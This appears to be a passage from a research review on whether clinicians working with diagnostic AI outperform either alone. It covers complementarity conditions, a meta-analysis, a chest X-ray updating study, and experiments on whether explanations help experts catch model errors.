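The main weakness of this view is that people may ask for things that don't improve their decisions, or dislike things that do, as in the experiments on over-reliance that Tim Miller cited. Merlin's users expressed curiosity about every aspect of its AI in a survey, but half of those interviewed said they would not go far out of their way to learn about it.

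Experts can also like an aid for bad reasons. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested software that finds brief awakenings in sleep recordings, which are signals rather than images. Users gave the software an average trust rating of 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their confidence in their own scoring at 8.4. The researchers concluded that some of this trust was misplaced. A designer relying only on the ratings would have counted the explanations as a success.

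A Danish radiologist told Zając and colleagues that if they were 95% sure of a diagnosis and the AI agreed, they would be 100% sure. If the model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the radiologist's, its agreement would raise the probability that the diagnosis was correct from 95% to about 99.4%. The figure would be lower if the radiologist and the model tended to make the same mistakes. The AI would give the radiologist the reassurance they asked for even when it agreed with a wrong diagnosis.

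The questions researchers ask can also limit the solutions they consider. Zając and colleagues asked how AI could help, but some of the problems they observed had simpler solutions. The Kenyan hospital could have fixed its urgency markings without a model. At a Danish hospital, a messaging function let radiologists send a difficult case to a colleague in moments, and one radiologist called it among the best things about the system.

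Watching people work avoids part of this problem. The German researchers could see that radiologists were using calculators and printed maps, without relying on anyone's opinion. Observation is good evidence of where time goes and where mistakes can enter, but weaker evidence of how to fix either. A radiologist had suggested the colours that were misread, and the designers discovered the problem only when other radiologists tried the screen.

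## Can an expert with a model do better than either alone?

An expert and a model achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Improving on the expert alone is much easier, because if the model is more accurate than the expert, the expert can simply copy its answers. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that it is then unclear why anyone would keep the expert in the process, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

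An expert with a model can do better than either alone only if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer is right when they disagree. Suppose again that an expert is right in 75 of 100 cases and a model in 80. The table shows two ways their errors could overlap.

| | Unrelated errors | Reader repeats all the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 60 | 75 |
| Only the reader right | 15 | 0 |
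| Only the model right | 20 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Correct decisions if the reader always picks the right answer | 95 | 80 |
| Correct decisions if the reader tosses a coin when they disagree | 77.5 | 77.5 |

If the reader repeats all the model's errors, even perfect judgement about when to trust the model cannot raise the total above 80. If their errors are unrelated, such judgement could add 15 correct cases, but a reader who settles disagreements by tossing a coin does worse than the model. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this difficulty by having a second expert settle disagreements, but an expert working alone with an aid has to settle them without that help.

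### Counting the corrections

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns these requirements into conditions that researchers can check by counting cases. Each case gets three digits, which show whether the expert's unaided answer, the model's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. For example, 101 means that the expert was right, the model was wrong, and the expert kept the right answer.

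Suppose the expert never abandons an answer that the model shares. The final decision then differs from the model's answer only where the expert overrules the model. Each correct overruling (101) adds a right answer compared with the model alone, and each mistaken one (010) takes one away. The same reasoning works for cases where the expert gives way to the model, so:

- accuracy together − model's accuracy = P(101) − P(010)
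- accuracy together − expert's accuracy = P(011) − P(100)

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, conditions that Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the model is more accurate than the expert, researchers only need to check Human Correction, because a pair that beats the model also beats the expert. If experts sometimes reject an answer they share with the model, both differences shrink by P(110) − P(001), the share of cases where they discard a correct shared answer minus the share where they fix a wrong one.

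Complementarity and appropriate reliance can each occur without the other. By a common definition, reliance is appropriate if experts accept most correct advice and reject most wrong advice. In the case of unrelated errors in the table above, an expert who accepts 11 of the 20 correct pieces of advice and rejects 8 of the 15 wrong ones meets this definition. That expert makes 60 + 11 + 8 = 79 correct decisions, one fewer than the model alone.

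Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of decisions by clinicians. The last two columns below show the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the model's was different.

| Task | Expert alone | Model alone | Together | Overruled model correctly | Overruled model wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
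| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in bowel videos | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Expert and model together were more accurate than either alone in the last three rows, which are also the three where the experts started out more accurate than the model. In the ulcerative colitis study, this happened even though the experts rejected about two thirds of the correct suggestions that contradicted them, so complementarity did not depend on appropriate reliance. The largest gain, on spinal fractures, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions. In 26 cases, they agreed with the model at first but then changed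 their answer. Sixteen of those changes were wrong, but the other corrections more than made up for them.

Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that experts in the first four studies in the table relied on the model too little. They rejected 59% to 84% of its correct suggestions, and kept about 85% to 91% of their own right answers when the model contradicted them. Campagner and colleagues explain the failure in these studies differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong model discourages experts from correcting it. In all seven studies, the experts gave their own answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Five of the studies used a simulated model, and experts may behave differently with a real one whose strengths they can learn.

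### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

The same pattern appears in a much larger collection of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

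The researchers put all the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
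| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most image diagnosis (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text, the combination showed a small gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19).

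Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the interface, participant pool and model accuracy (73%) the same across tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to copy it every time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another probable reason is that a model that is worse than the expert leaves more mistakes for the expert to correct.

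The overall average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital because results varied widely, and sampling error explains only about 2% of that variation. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person or the AI in advance. In those, the two together did slightly better than either alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that researchers publish results more readily when AI helps people do better than they do alone, so the +0.64 may be too high.

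The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of them predate the leading language models and that they often used simple classifiers, so the averages may not describe work with current systems. But newer models are usually more accurate, and the combinations in the meta-analysis did worst where the AI was already better than the people.

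### 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases

The most detailed evidence on image readers comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 professional radiologists worked on 324 past cases from Stanford, in an interface similar to the ones they normally use. Most were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

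Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with the model's predictions
- the X-ray with the patient's clinical history
- the X-ray with both

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions were probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 classifier that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and took only the image as input. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy and saw its output on 50 example cases.

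The researchers used three designs because each had a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists saw different patients in each condition, which avoided memory effects but ruled out comparing one radiologist's two readings of the same patient. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the model and then again with it.

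For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, who had seen both the X-ray and the history. Their main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (a shadow where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

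The model ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an area under the curve of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its output with a radiologist's unaided probability reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the model lacked, so the two together could do better than either alone.

Seeing the model's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, though it brought their probabilities 18.3% closer to the model's and slowed them down by about 4%. The clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4.0%.

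Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced it among those who had been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent. A rational reader would ignore unhelpful information, and so could not become less accurate on average by seeing more of it. The losses must therefore come from how radiologists combined the model's predictions with their own judgment.

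### The updating equation

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the readings:

log(final odds) = b × log(model's ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The model's ratio is the one used in the weight of evidence, with the model's output as the evidence and the finding as the hypothesis. The radiologist gives weight b to the model's information and weight d to their own. For a perfectly rational radiologist, both weights equal 1, and the ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen in the image.

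The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the model. In that version, they also treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

In this invented example, a finding occurs in 10% of patients, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of the finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows what should happen, and what the fitted equation predicts, for two possible outputs from the model.

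| | Model's output: 40% | Model's output: 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio if the radiologist's reading is ignored | 6 | 0.18 |
| Ratio among X-rays the radiologist puts at 20% (invented) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Correct final probability | 17% | 9% |
| Probability predicted for a typical radiologist | 32% | 16% |

An output of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, six times the starting odds of 1 to 9, so taken alone it is evidence for the finding. But the output reflects the same shadow the radiologist saw. Among X-rays with a shadow like this, the model might usually give more than 40% when the finding is present, so 40% would be slight evidence against the finding. If it multiplies the radiologist's odds by 0.8, the correct odds are 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2, or 17%. The typical radiologist instead arrives at (1/4)^0.88 × 6^0.26, which is about 0.47, or 32%. That is further from the correct answer than the radiologist's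 estimate of 20% before seeing the model's output.

When the model's output is 2%, the typical radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. Giving the model too little weight can waste good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mistake alone never makes a decision worse than it would be without advice. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap. Telling radiologists to trust the model more would therefore move them closer to the correct answer when the output is 2%, but further from it when the output is 40%.

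The experimental results fit this account. In 22.5% of readings, the two ratios pointed in opposite directions, as they do for the 40% output, and the model's predictions made radiologists less accurate. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap made the change too small or exactly right, and accuracy improved considerably. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the ratio was too large, and accuracy fell slightly, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

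The equation describes the radiologists' answers, not their reasoning. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the model works. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not this part of the analysis, so a new experiment should test its findings.

### Giving each case to one of them

If radiologists can't combine a model's output with their own judgment well, a hospital might do better to choose how each case is decided. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, which uses the model's score to assign each case to the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the model's output. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and, based on the radiologists' recommendations, treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding.

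When a missed finding costs less than about $100, the model should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, but only 51% even when the cost is very high. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the model's output. Having radiologists read every X-ray would cost $10 per case, and the policy with the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 of that.

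A perfectly rational radiologist would do best with the model's output in nearly every case worth a radiologist's time. The argument for having the radiologist and the model work separately therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they update on the model's output, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, but a real X-ray may show several. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might behave differently if they knew that the hospital sent them only certain cases.

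A decision aid can do more than show or hide a prediction. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose software that decides for each case whether to consult the expert, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. It learns from records of how people responded to different displays, and it can adapt without retraining when an expert's time becomes more expensive.

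### Which radiologists benefit

In the Agarwal experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the model's help. It is hard to tell in advance who will benefit. In an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that unaided skill did not consistently predict benefit.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the data for all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy without the model. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 88% of the time has a gap of seven points. When assessing the model's benefit on a given case, Martin calculated the radiologist's skill and calibration from their other cases. Otherwise, one unlucky unaided reading would make the radiologist look both less skilled and helped more by the model.

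Less accurate radiologists gained more from the model, as did better-calibrated ones (those with a smaller confidence gap). Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. This makes sense if radiologists need both room to improve and a fair idea of when their own answers are doubtful.

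These differences are modest, and the result for calibration was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration or looked only at the 33 radiologists who had read every patient's images in all four conditions. The analysis also doesn't show that teaching a radiologist to be better calibrated would increase the benefit.

Martin did find a small average improvement with the model, from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about one extra correct answer in every 190. This doesn't really conflict with the result of Agarwal and colleagues, because Martin counted yes-or-no answers over 15 findings, while they focused on probabilities for two. The improvement is relative to unaided radiologists, so it is not evidence of complementarity.

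### The old classifier and the expert panel

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these X-rays. It might also produce fewer of the middling outputs that did the most harm. But radiologists could still ignore the overlap between its reading and their own, because that mistake doesn't depend on a particular model. A better model would also leave them fewer errors to correct. The classifier's age is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact weights and share of cases to delegate, but a weaker reason to expect that radiologists working with a current model would outperform the model alone.

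Using an expert panel as the standard is a more serious problem. If all five radiologists missed a faint nodule and the model detected it, the model was marked wrong. This probably made the model look worse than it was. The panel had also seen the clinical history, so showing it to participants would bring their answers closer to the panel's even if the history misled everyone. Some of the measured benefit of the history may therefore reflect agreement between people with the same information rather than greater accuracy.

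The main results held when Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other standards, including one based on the average opinion of the other participants and one limited to cases where the panel was clearly on one side. These checks address borderline cases and the choice of panel, but they all rely on radiologists' opinions, so they can't reveal a mistake that radiologists share. Most of these findings have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition, so the patients with test results are not a representative sample.

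A lack of feedback may also have held the radiologists back. They saw 50 examples of the model's output but never learned whether it had been right about a patient. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Combinations did somewhat better in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but the difference could be due to chance.

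No study in the meta-analysis directly compared people with and without feedback, so other features of the experiments may explain the difference. Feedback in radiology is also slow and incomplete. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient, and a scan read as normal rarely leads to a test that could show the reading was wrong.

### What is left for the expert as models improve

As a model becomes more accurate, an expert has to be much more selective about overruling it. Suppose a reader is right 75% of the time, makes errors unrelated to the model's, and rejects 80% of the model's wrong suggestions, as advised people did in the pooled data of *Beyond AI advice*. The table shows how many correct suggestions the reader can reject before the pair does worse than the model alone.

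| Model's accuracy | Cases per 1,000 where only the reader is right | Cases per 1,000 where only the model is right | Correct suggestions the reader can reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 150 | 200 | 60% |
| 95% | 38 | 238 | 13% |
| 99% | 8 | 248 | 2% |

People who received advice in those datasets rejected 66% of the correct suggestions that contradicted them, which is too many to do better than even the 80% model alone. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the reader would have to pick out about eight mistakes among 256 disagreements. A more skilled reader would do better, but few could improve as fast as a model that gets better every few months.

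So far, experts have been able to draw on information that the model lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history helped radiologists, and CheXpert could not use it. That advantage is shrinking. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the doctors.

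The task was much wider than reading images, so these figures don't show how a current model compares with a radiologist on an X-ray. The doctors were generalists, whereas a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. The study compared the system with doctors who were not using it, so the figures don't show whether a doctor using the system would do better than either alone.

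Even so, the study weakens the argument that experts will always contribute the context, because MAI-DxO gathers the history and chooses the next test itself. Much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the next generation of models may widen the gap even if the system works the same way. Experts are most likely to keep their advantage in context when the information never reaches a computer, such as something a patient mentions only in person.

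Experts may also be worth keeping for benefits that average accuracy doesn't measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors prevent rare but disastrous mistakes. An expert might also notice that a model has started to fail at a new hospital, as one of the chest X-ray models did with oedema at Stanford. Neither benefit is guaranteed, since an expert who overrules the model at random won't prevent such mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that a model and a radiologist can be substitutes in diagnosing a scan but still complement each other across the whole job, which includes much that the model doesn't do.

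### What would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that compares a current model alone, experts alone and experts using the model on the same cases. The correct answers would have to come from something other than the opinion of similar experts. That could be a biopsy of every skin lesion, including the ones that look harmless, several years of follow-up for mammograms, or a CT scan of every patient soon after a chest X-ray. Such studies are expensive because they require tests on patients whom nobody suspects of being ill.

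The experiment should also vary whether experts learn the correct answers as they go, since the meta-analysis can't show whether feedback causes better results. Some experts should practise on cases where they and the model have reacted to the same feature. If they learned to allow for the overlap, it would be worth showing radiologists the model's output for more cases. If they didn't, there would be a stronger case for assigning each X-ray to either the radiologist or the model.

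A hospital would need more than a yes or no on complementarity to decide what to do. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two poor decision-makers can achieve it just by being less bad together. The expert and model can also do better overall but worse for one group of patients, or take more of the expert's time than the gain is worth. Researchers should therefore publish the size of the gain, the time it took and the results for different groups. If they also published the expert's answer, the model's answer and the final decision for every case, others could count the corrections.

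Finally, the experiment should include a version in which the model receives the same clinical history as the expert. If experts with the model still did better than the model alone, their judgement would be improving the results. If their advantage disappeared, it would have come from the clinical history, which a hospital could give to the model directly.

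## Do explanations help experts catch the model's mistakes?

Explanations may help experts reject a model's wrong answers while accepting its right ones, as the recommend-and-explain view holds, or they may make every answer more convincing. Average accuracy can't separate the two effects, since following a model more closely raises accuracy whenever the model is better than the person. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what people do when the model is wrong.

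Few studies have tested whether explanations help experts catch the model's mistakes. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that only two showed clinicians any explanation. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

### Two chest X-ray experiments from 2023

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some X-rays also had an annotation marking where the problem was. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7% among the internal and emergency physicians, who then did about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists'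 gain of 3.4% could have been due to chance.

Every suggestion in that experiment was correct, so the annotations could have raised accuracy either by helping physicians see the disease or by making them more trusting. The result therefore doesn't show whether annotations help physicians catch mistakes. It does suggest that people with less training in reading X-rays benefit more from knowing where to look.

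*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician assessed two patients unaided, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

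| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps contained a clue to the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use that clue, a clinician would have to know that the bright areas had driven the prediction, notice that they lay on bone, and conclude that the model was estimating age. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

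### Four displays for skin disease

Plain-language reasons should be easier to understand than a heat map. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the researchers ran the experiments in 2024 with models of that period.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training had a short lesson on the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model got ten of the 12 right. In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians each entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The model got an average of 9.5 of the 12 right.

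The researchers assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the model's prediction and its confidence
- the same with a heat map
- the same with three training images that had the predicted label
- the same with written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images

GPT-4V did not make the diagnosis. The researchers gave it their own classifier's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that answer.

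Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the model. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. The next table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
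| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This pattern would occur if the explanations persuaded people to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. If the explanations had helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the displays with larger gains would have had smaller losses. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, but the loss was significantly larger with written reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

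Written reasons still gave the best overall result because the model was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they give higher accuracy overall if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. If the model were right only half the time, the prediction alone would lower accuracy by 3.0 points and written reasons would lower it by 3.9. This assumes that people would trust the worse model just as much, which they might well do if they never learned the correct answers.

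The quality of the reasons mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons raised lay accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did and by 9.2 points more than similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

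Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't there, so invented details weren't the main source of harm either. More often, it cited standard criteria that the picture met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text described one half of the mole as not matching the other. A lay person who had just learned about asymmetry could see some in the photograph and feel reassured that the classifier was right, without knowing that benign moles can look like this too.

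### How much the physicians had to lose

The physicians' results look very different. The model raised how often their first diagnosis was correct from 11.5% to about 33%. Showing only the prediction helped most, adding 25.8 percentage points, and written reasons helped least, adding 17.7, though this difference could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, none of the displays changed their accuracy much.

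Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they check it against what they already know. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu adds that less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. That is a plausible account of the lay results, but the physicians' unaided accuracy makes it hard to judge how well they resist wrong advice.

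These physicians had even less accuracy to lose than the physicians who tested 2-factor retrieval. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have diagnosed about 44 correctly without help, or about 11 for each display. Their accuracy could then have fallen by at most about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for the lay people, and each display's estimate depends on a handful of answers. Accuracy also misses over-reliance when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis, because both score zero.

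The physicians did not follow the model blindly. Copying its answers would have made them right about 79% of the time, but they included the correct diagnosis among their three in only about 60% of cases. They evidently rejected many correct suggestions or ranked them below other diagnoses. Some of their apparent resistance to error may have been a general reluctance to follow the model.

To separate experience from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and found that more of the students were "deferential". This is the best evidence for the protective effect of experience, but the measure is poor for such a hard task. People count as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the model was wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of counting as deferential,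 by missing all of the two or three photographs the model got wrong. The measure therefore reflects lack of skill as well as deference. For the same reason, the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before seeing the model's output is partly built into the definition.

The comparison of human-first with AI-first has the same problem. Seeing the model's output first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, which could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those shown written reasons. But the physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with only about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either experiment. Other studies test the order more directly.

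Written reasons did seem to help physicians judge when they were likely to be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 when they worked without the model. Physicians can refer patients to a dermatologist when they know they are likely to be wrong, so this could matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy. The result is worth testing again with a larger group.

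The classifier in the physicians' experiment was also less accurate than it seemed to them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each disease, was only 48% for the four diseases that made up most of the task, but the researchers chose photographs so that participants would see it succeed about 79% of the time. In a clinic, it would have given physicians wrong advice far more often.

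### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a more favourable answer. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, giving 2,020 assessments. Every case had a short written history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked unaided. The others saw either a brief answer from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 produced the diagnoses as well as the explanations.

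In the table below, a radiologist "followed" the model if their diagnosis matched its first suggestion. For a fair comparison, the last two columns cover cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were both correct and cases where both were incorrect.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no aid | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
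| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (80% within the five) | +2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to spot errors in the model's reasoning.

But the format also changed how often the model was right. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 correct when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a brief answer, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have scored five points higher with the step-by-step version. The radiologists actually scored 7.2 points higher, so the more accurate diagnoses could account for most of the difference. Copying the step-by-step answers would have scored 15 points higher than copying the first diagnosis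 on each ranked list, which is more than the 9.7 points the radiologists gained.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. They also compared the formats on just the cases where all three were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists scored 94% on these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the brief answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Scores that high suggest the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so this comparison is a weak test of whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

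The last column of the table addresses the question more directly. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with a brief answer (31%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time if it did not. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mostly without relying on the reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the rates come from different cases for each format and include diagnoses the radiologists would have reached anyway. Still, they give little support to the idea that the reasoning exposed the model's errors.

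Radiologists did badly with the ranked list when its first diagnosis was wrong, although the correct one was second in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses make a list seem complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This can't fully explain the result, because radiologists often chose the wrong first diagnosis when the correct one was just below it. A ranked list from the model is different from evidence about the user's own hypotheses, but the result is still relevant to designers of evaluative AI who plan to rank hypotheses.

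GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the experiment found no complementarity. GPT-4's successors are much stronger, and differences in accuracy between formats may shrink as models improve.

### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps users catch a model's mistakes depends partly on what they already know. A specialist who reads that a border is irregular can compare that remark with hundreds of remembered cases, while a lay person has little else on which to base a decision. For the same reason, specialists may need the explanation less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement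 from the prediction was significant, but the further improvement from the heat map was not.

Knowledge helps only if the user can check the explanation against something. In the experiment with respiratory failure, clinicians had to work out why the highlighted area mattered. The written reasons about moles were easy to check, but checking them did little to show whether the model's answer was right. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists could compare the reasoning with the written history, which sometimes revealed the scan result. In their example case, the history included a mass behind the patient's right eye, found on MRI, and masses in the liver, found on other scans. Much of GPT-4's reasoning repeats these facts. Readers who start with only an image would have less to check the reasoning against.

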